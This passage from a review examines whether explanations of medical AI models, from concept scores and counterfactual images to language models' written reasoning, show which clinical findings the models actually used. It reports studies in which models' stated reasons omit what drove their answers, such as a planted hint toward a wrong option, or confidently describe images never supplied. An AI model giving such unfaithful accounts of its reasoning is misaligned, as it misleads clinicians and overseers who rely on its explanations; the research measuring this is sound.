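4. Take images from one diagnostic class, nudge the network's activity in that direction, and see whether the score for that class rises.

For a single image, the result of the nudge is

$$S(x)=\nabla h_k\bigl(f(x)\bigr)\cdot v$$

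where *f*(*x*) is the layer's activity, *v* is the concept activation vector and *h*ₖ is the score for class *k*, calculated from that activity. The sign's overall score is the share of images in the class for which *S*(*x*) is positive. A result near 1 means that the sign consistently raises the class score, and a result near 0 means that it consistently lowers it, which would expose a reversed sign. To rule out chance, the researchers repeat the procedure with many different sets of comparison images, typically 500, and keep only signs whose scores consistently differ from 0.5.

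Kim and colleagues checked the method on networks that could recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers either from the picture itself or from a caption printed on it. They tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out which of the two each network had relied on, and the concept scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who tried to work out the same thing from heatmaps were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

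They then examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the signs that doctors use had high scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) correctly scored highly, but so did a category of haemorrhages and aneurysms that is more typical of grade 2. The network also often graded mild cases as 2 instead of 1, and the doctor advising the team said she would like to make it give that category less weight for grade 1.

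In this example, a mismatch with clinical criteria pointed to a part of the model that made mistakes, but it is less clear that the mismatch explains them. If haemorrhages raise the score for grade 1, that alone should make the network choose grade 1 more often, but its mistake was to choose grade 2. Nobody changed the weight given to haemorrhages to see whether the errors stopped. The network also relied too much on a sign, so the example doesn't show that the method can find a neglected one.

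The method can miss that a model underweights a sign. It measures the share of images with a positive response and ignores the size of each response, so a sign that raises the model's score only slightly in every image still gets the highest possible result, 1. Kim and colleagues mention that a different summary could include the size. A result near 0.5 is also ambiguous, because the sign may have no effect or may raise the model's score in half the images and lower it in the rest.

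Collecting the examples is also difficult, especially in medical imaging, as Salahuddin and colleagues note. If most of the images with haemorrhages came from one clinic's camera, the vector might represent the camera instead. One check is to sort other images by how closely they match the vector and see what the top ones have in common.

### Five skin cancer classifiers

An auditor who doesn't know which signs to ask about can have software alter an image until the prediction changes, and then ask a doctor what is different. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) used this method to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless look-alikes. Alex DeGrave, who also led the study of COVID-19 networks that relied on letters in X-rays, worked with a team that included dermatologists. Two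 of the classifiers were academic systems (DeepDerm and ModelDerm), two were phone apps (Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection), and the fifth copied the design of a competition winner.

For each classifier, the team trained image generators to produce two realistic versions of a picture, one that the classifier rated benign and one that it rated malignant. Two dermatologists, working independently and without knowing which version was which, judged which looked more like melanoma and described in their own words every difference they noticed. The team used both ordinary photographs and dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument, and compared the results with how dermatologists use each sign.

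| Sign | What it means to dermatologists | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Suggests melanoma | All used it, but ModelDerm reversed it on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | Suggests melanoma | Generally used it the same way |
| Irregular network of pigment | Suggests melanoma | DeepDerm and both apps used it on dermoscopic images |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Specific sign of melanoma | Some used it, most clearly the competition model |
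| Pinker surrounding skin | No established meaning | Most responded, but in different directions |
| Hair on surrounding skin | No established meaning | Usually pointed to benign on dermoscopic images |

The clearest fault is ModelDerm's reversal of a sign of disease. It classified one melanoma as benign, and the version of the image that it would have classified as malignant had a lighter lesion, the opposite of what a dermatologist would expect. Its developers had never trained it on dermoscopic images, so it may not have learned to interpret them.

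The evidence that a classifier neglects a sign is weaker. ModelDerm and the competition model didn't stand out for using irregular pigment networks, but how often a sign appears in these comparisons depends on the classifier and also on how many pictures the sign is relevant to, what the generator tends to change, and what the dermatologists can see. A classifier could rely heavily on a subtle or rare sign that hardly ever appears in the comparisons.

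DeGrave and colleagues checked one finding without a generator by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and running the classifiers again. Making the images pinker made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, as expected from the dermatologists' descriptions. The team couldn't do this for most other signs, because no reliable tool could add something like a pigment network without changing the rest of the image.

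Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that using a generator explains one black box with another, so the generator's biases can be confused with the classifier's. Their method takes a healthy-looking image, finds a similar one that the classifier labels as diseased, and identifies a small set of pixels sufficient for that label. It then gradually shifts the pixels in a chosen region of the healthy-looking image towards those pixels' values until the classifier's label changes.

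An auditor can choose which region of the image to edit, for example a part of the brain where the classifier missed a tumour. The edited patch needn't look like real disease, since it is useful to know if a meaningless smudge makes the classifier report a tumour. But because such a smudge can change the classifier's answer, a changed answer doesn't show that the classifier recognises the sign a doctor would look for.

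### Removing the sign from the image

The most direct test is to erase a sign from an image, or add one, and run the model again. This is like changing a diabetes diagnosis in a record. If a model still reports a polyp after someone erases it, its answer didn't depend on the polyp.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, ran this test on models that answer written questions about images. The images came from colonoscopies, chest X-rays, breast ultrasounds and other scans, and experts had outlined a lesion in 219 of them. Software erased each lesion and filled the gap with matching tissue. Nine leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, still reported between 41% and 62% of the erased lesions. One likely reason is that a question such as "Is there a polyp?" makes a polyp seem probable.

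The editing itself can mislead in both directions. A model might notice the repair and answer "no" for that reason, so Gurram also made control images in which the software erased a patch of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion alone. The measure of interest is

$$\text{gap}=P(\text{no finding or unsure}\mid\text{lesion erased})-P(\text{no finding or unsure}\mid\text{other patch erased})$$

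A model that always outputs "no" has a gap of zero, and a model that responds equally to any edit has a gap of zero on average. The nine models had gaps between 0.27 and 0.47. MedScope-4B, a small model that Gurram trained on edited images, had a gap of 0.76 and reported only 10% of the erased lesions.

An edit can also fail to remove the sign. Two trainee physicians reviewed a sample of the images without knowing which were edited, and still saw a finding in 55% of their readings of erased images. They could barely tell edited images from real ones, so the repairs looked natural, but some must have left traces of the lesion or other signs of the same disease. For instance, a brain tumour can displace nearby tissue, which stays displaced in the image after the tumour is erased. A model that still reports a tumour may be correctly using that displacement as evidence.

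The physicians' readings supported the erasures best in colonoscopy, where the leading models still reported 45% of the erased polyps, compared with 1% for MedScope-4B. This is good evidence that the leading models' answers often didn't depend on the polyp. For the other kinds of image, the percentages combine the models' errors with the editing tool's. Newer editing tools, such as the one in *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026), restrict changes to a chosen region. This prevents accidental changes elsewhere but doesn't guarantee that the sign is gone.

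Erasing lesions can also make a model that misses a disease appear accurate, because it correctly reports nothing once the lesion is gone. When Gurram tested MedScope-4B on chest X-rays from a new source, it missed all 48 collapsed lungs. The first stage of its training had included only four images of the condition, and a later stage had made it less likely to report findings. After retraining with more examples, it found 53 of 100 collapsed lungs in new patients. Counting the missed cases of each disease was enough to reveal the omission, without explanations or image editing.

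## Whether a language model's stated reasons show which findings it used

Language models can explain their answers in sentences, which doctors find easier to read than a heatmap or a SHAP chart. But these models learned partly from medical textbooks and guidelines. If a patient with diabetes has a high predicted risk of a heart attack, a language model will probably cite the diabetes because textbooks do, even if the diagnosis had no effect on its estimate. A stated reason that agrees with the literature is therefore only weak evidence that the model used that factor. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that a model's reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused its answer. To find out whether it did, researchers have to change something and see if the answer changes too.

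### Explaining another model's prediction

Sometimes a language model explains another model's prediction. In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an XGBoost model to predict deaths in intensive care, with an AUC of 0.855. They gave a small language model each patient's data and predicted risk, and asked it to explain the prediction. They gave it no information about how XGBoost had calculated the risk, so its explanation could only be a guess based on medical knowledge.

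For 14 patients, the researchers compared the factors in the explanation with the three inputs that had the largest SHAP values. They divided the number of factors that appeared on both lists by the number that appeared on at least one. If each list has three factors and they share one, the overlap is 1/5, or 0.2. The average overlap was 0.171, and half the explanations had no factor in common with SHAP's top three. Yet 13 of the 14 explanations matched the model's prediction of high or low risk, which was easy because the prompt included the predicted risk.

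The team also tried a four-step version that applied clinical guidelines before writing the explanation.

| Measure | Single prompt | Four steps with guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with SHAP's top three | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| Matched the predicted direction of risk | 92.9% | 78.6% |
| Use of guideline criteria (0 to 1) | 0.143 | 0.762 |
| Clinical plausibility (0 to 1) | 0.671 | 0.700 |

The guidelines made the explanations sound more medical, but the explanations did not match the findings the model used any more closely. The fall in overlap could be due to chance because the comparison included only 14 patients, and SHAP is an imperfect measure of what a model uses. Missing data may also explain some of the mismatch. Lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply, was one of XGBoost's most influential inputs, but 81.5% of the test records had no lactate value for the language model to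 cite.

### Explaining its own prediction

A language model might explain a prediction better if it made the prediction itself. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in Pediatric Diabetes Outcome Prediction from Multimodal Medical Records* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes Cedar, a system that uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to predict outcomes such as high blood pressure in young people with diabetes. Cedar lists the values from the patient's record that supposedly support each prediction. Only 4 of the 70,246 values it cited didn't match the record.

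To find out whether the cited values had driven the predictions, the researchers hid parts of the record and ran the model again. They used two measures:

$$\text{sufficiency}=1-|p_{\text{full record}}-p_{\text{cited values only}}|$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=\frac{\text{cited values whose removal moves } p \text{ by at least } 0.10}{\text{all cited values tested}}$$

Here *p* is the predicted probability. Average sufficiency was 0.95, so hiding everything Cedar hadn't cited moved the prediction by only five percentage points on average. Comprehensiveness, which is measured by removing one cited value at a time, was 0.08 for type 2 diabetes and 0.05 for type 1.

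These results are compatible because Cedar cited an average of 26 to 29 values per prediction, and many of them overlap. For example, when one blood sugar reading is missing, readings from other visits make up for it. The citations were far from arbitrary, since hiding the ten most important cited values together moved the prediction by 0.32, compared with 0.065 for ten values chosen at random.

Neither measure can show that the model ignored a factor it didn't cite. Comprehensiveness tests only the cited values. Sufficiency is tested by hiding the uncited values, but it can miss effects that matter to a patient. Suppose an explanation of the 55-year-old woman's PREVENT risk left out her diabetes. Hiding the diagnosis would lower her estimated risk from 8.0% to 3.5%. Sufficiency would then be 0.955, slightly better than Cedar's average, even though diabetes had more than doubled the estimate.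 If the explanation had cited diabetes, comprehensiveness would have counted it as making no difference, because the 4.5-point change is below the 10-point threshold.

Even a perfect sufficiency of 1 could occur because the effects of several uncited factors cancelled out, or because a cited value carried the same information as an uncited one. Hiding a value can also affect the prediction differently from changing it. If a patient's blood pressure is normal, the prediction may stay the same when the reading is hidden but rise sharply when it is changed to a high one.

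Cedar's reasons were not very useful for spotting its mistakes. Two endocrinologists read only the citations and reasoning for 63 predictions, 31 of which were wrong. For 29 of those 31, at least one endocrinologist reached the same wrong conclusion.

### Changing a fact in the question

A more direct approach is to change one clinical fact and check whether the findings that affect the answer are the ones the explanation mentions. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, developed a test of this kind:

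1. A second language model lists the facts in a question, such as the patient's symptoms and test results.
2. It rewrites the question with one fact changed or removed and everything else the same.
3. The model under test answers each version 50 times, explaining its answer each time.
4. The researchers measure how much the edit shifts the spread of answers, and how often the explanations present that fact as a reason.

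The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the shift in the model's answers. It is zero if the model gives each answer as often as it did before the edit, and it grows as those frequencies change. For example, if a model picks one of two options 90% of the time before the edit and 60% after it, the divergence is 0.31. The explanations' faithfulness is the correlation, across all the facts in a question, between each fact's effect and how often the explanations cite it.

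On 30 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions, average faithfulness was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimates were very uncertain, with a range of 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude. The researchers only removed facts from these questions, rather than changing them, because it is hard to say how a small change in a test result should affect the answer.

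One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice, insists she is fat and refuses food. It asks for the best long-term treatment. The table shows the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Fact | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert and oriented on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Blood pressure and pulse | 0.07 | 100% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

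The explanations never cited the fact with the largest effect on the answer. They also cited vital signs that had little effect, and this mismatch matters most here. A doctor who read the explanations would think the model had given weight to the low blood pressure, but removing it barely changed the answer.

The divergence, like the bars in a SHAP chart, measures the size of a factor's effect but not its direction, so an auditor looking for factors the model has reversed needs to see the answers themselves.

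Larger studies have used simpler versions of this test. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models to name the key concepts behind their answers to 150 MedQA questions, then deleted each concept from the question. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts. The figure was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%). The researchers take this as a sign that models reach correct answers by shortcuts. But a well-supported diagnosis should stay the same when one finding is removed, so a low figure may also mean that the case was clear.

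Some of the changes may also be noise. In the paper's worked example, GPT-4o mini changed its answer after one of three rewordings that kept all the clinical details. The example counts DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, as a concept that drove the answer, although the model inferred that diagnosis and the paper's summary of the case doesn't mention it.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, also checked whether the written reasoning changed when they edited the question, for example by replacing "acute" with "chronic" or changing the patient's age. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of these edits neither changed the answer nor showed up in the reasoning. When they asked Llama 3.1 how to prevent chronic mountain sickness, it reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug as before.

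That figure is less worrying than it sounds, because most answers didn't need to change. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. A more telling result is that the models were about as accurate when the researchers corrupted the models' written reasoning or didn't ask for any.

*Faithful or Just Plausible* provides the clearest evidence that a model's stated reasons can leave out something that influenced its answer. The study added a hint to 100 MedQA questions saying a wrong option was correct. ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose that option between 74% and 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. A referral letter that names a suspected diagnosis could influence a model in the same way, and the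 explanation might attribute the answer to the patient's symptoms instead.

### Taking away the image

Researchers can test whether a model uses a medical image to answer a question by removing the whole image. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues picked 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the images and 37.7% without them, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Its score without images fell to 20% when the researchers replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones, which suggests it had been using the original options as clues.

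Models can also give reasons for their answers when the image is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models about images they had not supplied. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time, and these descriptions looked no different from those of real images. The team also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. It beat radiologists by more than 10% on a test set, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from those written by people.

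A model may answer a question even when its output identifies a problem with the input. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), a model's responses to 35 of 60 exam questions mentioned that the image was blank, but the model declined to answer at most 6. Confidence is not a reliable guide either. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the average confidence of MedGemma, Google's medical model, rose from 57 to 95 out of 100 when the mammogram was blank or absent. Another model, Lingshu-7B, reached the correct category in its written reasoning 57.6% of the time but gave the correct final answer only 10.3% of the time. Judging that model by its reasoning would therefore greatly overestimate how well it used what it had described.

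These tests show what a model does without an image, but it may still use the image when it has one. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) therefore swapped each chest X-ray for another patient's and kept the question the same. A model that recognises a collapsed lung should change its answer when the new patient doesn't have one and keep it when the new patient does.

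| Model | Correct answers that changed when the finding differed | Correct answers that changed when the finding was the same |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 15.0% | 13.6% |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 0% | 0% |

The first three models used the image, but kept about half their correct answers when those answers were no longer true. Mistral Small 4 changed its answers about equally often whether or not they were still true, so it was reacting to something other than the finding. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. On a set of questions where the finding was always present, always answering "yes" would score 100%, and a text-only model scored 91.8% without the X-rays.

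### Reading concepts inside the model

If stated reasons are unreliable, researchers can look for the finding in the model's internal activity. They can use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents this activity with a few active features out of thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 models that responded to mentions of Black patients. They turned it up while the models read hospital summaries and judged whether patients might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one, yet none of the written reasoning mentioned race. The feature also responded to words about cocaine and prison, so turning it up may have introduced those associations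 as well as race. Even so, the stated reasons left out something that influenced the answers.

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, went further and scored every feature's contribution to a prediction. Their models read intensive care discharge notes and predicted whether the patient would die within 30 days. The score for feature *j* is

$$A_j=\sum_t z_{t,j}\,\bigl(\nabla_t s\cdot d_j\bigr)$$

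where *z*ₜ,ⱼ is how active the feature is at word *t*, *d*ⱼ is the direction it represents in the model's internal activity, and ∇ₜ*s* is how sensitive the log-odds of death are to changes in that activity. The result estimates how much the log-odds would fall if the feature were removed.

To test the score, Mu and Chen removed about 180 features, one at a time, from each of 30 notes. The score's ranking of the features closely matched their ranking by actual effect, with an average rank correlation of 0.976. Its estimates of the size of each effect were less accurate, with an average relative error of 0.38.

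This check covers the arithmetic but not the names of the features. A language model generated each name from ten passages that strongly activated the feature, and no clinician checked the names. As a doctor would expect, palliative care raised the log-odds of death by 0.18 and walking independently lowered them by 0.29. But a soft abdomen with normal bowel sounds, which is reassuring, raised them by 0.21, and signs of clinical improvement raised them by 0.09. Either the model wrongly treated these findings as signs of higher risk or the features have the wrong names, and the scores don't show which.

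The score keeps its sign, unlike the bars in a SHAP chart. Mu and Chen average it only over notes in which the feature is active, so a rare illness can still rank highly.

Acute kidney failure, a serious danger in intensive care, raised the log-odds by only 0.02. That could mean the model nearly ignores it, or that other features carry most of the information. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) warns that sparse autoencoders can absorb a specific concept into a broader feature, leave some of the model's activity unexplained, and produce different features when retrained on the same data. A low score for one feature, or the lack of any feature for a known illness, is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores that illness. An auditor could test this more directly by deleting every sign of kidney failure from the notes, including the blood results, and running the model again.

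## Whether clinicians notice the gap

Even a faithful explanation reveals an ignored risk factor only if someone notices that the factor is missing. At the bedside, a clinician has to notice this from a heatmap or a short list of high-scoring inputs while a patient waits. In experiments, many clinicians have missed faults that the explanation clearly showed.

### Heatmaps in the wrong place

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised trial in *JAMA* in 2023 with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. Each participant read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, examination findings, blood results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. Participants were 73.0% accurate on the first two cases, which came without AI. The next six came with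 AI predictions, from a standard model in three cases and a deliberately biased one in the other three, and about half the participants also saw heatmaps. The last case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

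| What participants saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy that participants lost when using the biased models, and that gain could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped usefully, but they clearly didn't solve the problem. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the models' faults obvious and expected participants to notice them. Accuracy fell mainly because participants diagnosed diseases that the patients didn't have. Clinicians may behave differently with real patients than they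 did in this online survey.

These models relied on something irrelevant, which a heatmap can display as a bright patch in the wrong place. Neglect is harder to see because a clinician has to infer it from a missing highlight. Suppose a model diagnoses heart failure from fluid in the lungs but ignores the size of the heart. Its heatmap would highlight the lungs, which is a sensible place to look, and the clinician would have to notice that the heart wasn't highlighted. That by itself wouldn't prove that the model ignored the heart. If clinicians often miss a bright patch on the bones, they will probably miss the lack of one on the heart more often, although this trial didn't test that.

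### Explanations that match expectations

Clinicians often approve of an explanation because it matches what they already expect. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 interview study with cardiovascular staff, one clinician liked a SHAP chart because its top input, a blood marker of heart strain, was the one the clinician "would have guessed at first glance". Participants had mixed opinions on whether the charts were complete, but they generally thought the inputs shown were sufficient and asked for additions such as normal ranges. A model that ignored kidney function could have produced a chart with the same top input.

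Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) found in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* that explanations had negative effects on a substantial group of health professionals because of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs.

Researchers can make the same mistake when they design an explanation. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied a neural network that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. SHAP and integrated gradients both suggested that blood glucose was not an important input for some types of insulin. This could have been a warning that the network gave glucose too little weight, but the researchers treated it as a weakness of the explanation methods and built a new method that penalises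 explanations that conflict with medical knowledge.

Three specialists reviewed its output and helped refine the penalties. The share of explanation items that they judged to have the right input, direction and size rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. The dosing network itself did not change, so if it did neglect glucose, the new explanations would have hidden the problem. He and colleagues also tested the network by disrupting its inputs and found the results broadly consistent with their explanations, but the result they describe concerns earlier insulin doses, not glucose.

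Eight clinicians then tried the system on 40 patient records. Their average error, compared with doses chosen by an expert panel, was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the recommended dose and 0.89 with the dose and its explanation. The last improvement was not statistically significant. Average confidence rose from 7.2 out of 10 to 7.8 and then 8.5.

In ten cases, the researchers secretly replaced the explanations with faulty ones. They shuffled the inputs and their scores, so an input might appear with another input's effect. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to make medical sense. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for clinicians with one to three years' experience.

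This shows that bad explanations can do harm, but not that clinicians failed to notice them. The measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, and losing confidence is a reasonable response to an explanation that makes no sense. The recommended doses were also unchanged, so the test concerned a working model with a bad explanation. It did not cover an ignored risk factor, where the model is faulty but its explanation may look sensible.

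### Greater reliance on the model

Adding medical language to an explanation makes clinicians more likely to follow the model. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested this on 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before operations. They made a decision, saw a model's recommendation, and decided again. The recommendation came alone, with a SHAP plot, or with a SHAP plot and a clinical interpretation. Acceptance was highest when the clinical interpretation was included, and greater acceptance went along with greater trust.

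A common measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

$$w=\frac{\text{first estimate}-\text{final estimate}}{\text{first estimate}-\text{model's estimate}}$$

A score for reliance on the model is 0 if the clinician ignores the model and 1 if the clinician adopts its estimate. Among senior doctors, the average was 0.34 with the recommendation alone, 0.57 with SHAP and 0.73 with the clinical interpretation. Among residents, the corresponding averages were 0.51, 0.59 and 0.73.

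Whether giving the model more weight improves the estimate depends on who is right. The 55-year-old woman with diabetes has a PREVENT risk of 8.0%, but a faulty model that ignores diabetes predicts 3.5%. A doctor who starts with the right answer ends up at 6.5% if they give the model a weight of 0.34, and at 4.7% if they give it 0.73. If the doctor is the one who forgot the diabetes and the model is right, the same increase in weight moves the final estimate from 5.0% to 6.8%, closer to the correct 8.0%.

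The extra reliance would be harmless if clinicians withdrew it when the model was wrong. Several studies suggest that they often don't:

- Prinster and Mahmood (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, report on 220 physicians reading chest X-rays. They trusted explanations of the individual case more than explanations of the model in general, whether or not the AI's advice was correct.
- *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that when the AI was wrong, explanations containing correct information misled people into agreeing with it.
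- In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), clinicians who saw explained predictions about which patients needed hospital care went along with the AI 86% of the time on average.

Not every result points this way. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones, but also lists it among studies with signs of over-reliance or related biases. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a small study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they trusted them less. The paper contrasts this result with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied on AI less overall and followed correct advice more than incorrect.

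### Differences between clinicians

Average results can hide large differences between people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate fetal age from each of 65 ultrasound images of the head. The clinicians did this first without AI, then with a model's estimates, and then with both estimates and explanations. Each explanation showed which parts of the image resembled parts of images in the training data.

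The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates, and to 14.3 with explanations, though the second drop could be chance. With explanations, four of the ten participants did worse, and individual results ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit. With only ten participants, some of this variation may be noise.

Some participants noticed that the explanations looked wrong. One found that the highlighted areas often "bore no relationship to the test image", and another lost interest in the model altogether. But the model was usually more accurate than the participants, with an average error of 9.4 days. In the final stage, they wrongly ignored the model about twice as often as they wrongly followed it. An odd-looking explanation can therefore discourage people from using a good model, so an auditor would need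 to check whether it reflects a fault in the model.

Expertise may offer some protection. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles. When the AI was right, its prediction alone raised their accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, and adding a language model's explanation increased the gain to 13.4 points. When the AI was wrong, its prediction alone lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points, and adding the explanation increased the loss to 21.1 points.

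The study also asked 153 primary care doctors to do a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs. AI raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis by 21.5 percentage points, and incorrect AI predictions barely lowered it. The researchers call the doctors resilient, but without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. Better evidence of resilience is that 320 medical students relied on the AI more than the doctors did on the same task. But when doctors saw the AI's answer and a language model's explanation before making their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points.

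### What the better studies found

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies of image explanations. Most reported that explanations improved understanding and trust, but the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

| Participants | What they saw | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 118 non-experts | Counterfactual images or heatmaps | Counterfactuals did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction |
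| 97 clinicians | Heatmaps | High ratings for understanding and trust |
| 46 clinicians at six hospitals | Named anatomical features in pregnancy scans | Useful in about three-quarters of cases |
| 45 emergency physicians | Heatmaps during routine work | No change in diagnoses |
| 35 neurosurgeons | Heatmaps of brain scans | Accuracy 87.7% with AI alone, 88.5% with heatmaps |
| 31 geneticists | Heatmaps of faces | High satisfaction |
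| 28 clinicians | Increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions | Accuracy and understanding fell |
| 27 ophthalmologists | Six types of output | Many understood less than they thought |

Most of the favourable results are ratings by the people who saw the explanations. Heatmaps or extra detail brought no clear benefit in the studies where the review describes the effect on diagnoses, which are those of emergency physicians, neurosurgeons and breast cancer. The neurosurgeons are the same 35 whose plausibility ratings rose when they agreed with the model. When an explanation led these neurosurgeons to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

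Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations make clinicians safer, for example by including cases that the AI got wrong. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In the two studies that found a benefit, the explanations prompted clinicians to compare alternatives, either by presenting evidence for and against a diagnosis or by showing similar past cases. These studies involved only 10 and 16 clinicians, but the approach makes sense for spotting neglected factors, because evidence against the model's answer could include a finding that the model left out.

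Ud Din and colleagues also discuss *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, in which Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 19 intensive care doctors. The doctors paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

### Bedside use and audit

Defenders of explanations can reply that these studies mostly tested quick decisions about individual patients. An auditor has more time, can look at thousands of predictions together, and can work from a list of factors that ought to matter. This reply is strong because an auditor can compare patients with and without diabetes, while a clinician who sees one patient can't tell whether diabetes is missing from the top ten inputs because the model ignores it or because ten other inputs mattered more.

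Some evidence suggests that unhurried review can catch a model's faults. The doctors who questioned the asthma rule in the pneumonia project were reviewing the model while they weren't treating patients. In the experiment with hidden tags on X-rays, people who had been warned about such cues and used concept probing rejected the faulty classifiers. But the pneumonia rule was written in plain words, and the X-ray classifiers relied on the tags rather than ignoring them.

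*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) describes workshops in which an expert group convened by the British medicines regulator reviewed post-hoc explanations of models that predict heart attacks. One model had wrongly classified a patient as high-risk. The explanation chart listed age over 75, earlier stroke, kidney disease, an irregular heartbeat and high weight, and the group accepted all of these as clinically valid reasons. Even a panel with time to discuss the chart can therefore find every listed reason sensible when the prediction is wrong. The clinicians also said that such charts would take a long time to interpret in practice.

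In a study quoted in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), researchers came closer to looking for gaps by checking whether a short explanation contained all the evidence that clinicians considered significant. This can reveal evidence missing from the explanation, but someone still has to test whether the model ignored that evidence too.

Neither the workshops nor the insulin panel shows how often reviewers detect an ignored risk factor, because neither tested them on models with known omissions. In a proper test, researchers would remove a known risk factor's effect from some models and leave others intact. Trained reviewers would then examine all the models, with and without a checklist, and the researchers would count the omissions the reviewers found and the sound models they wrongly rejected.

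## How to audit a model against clinical evidence

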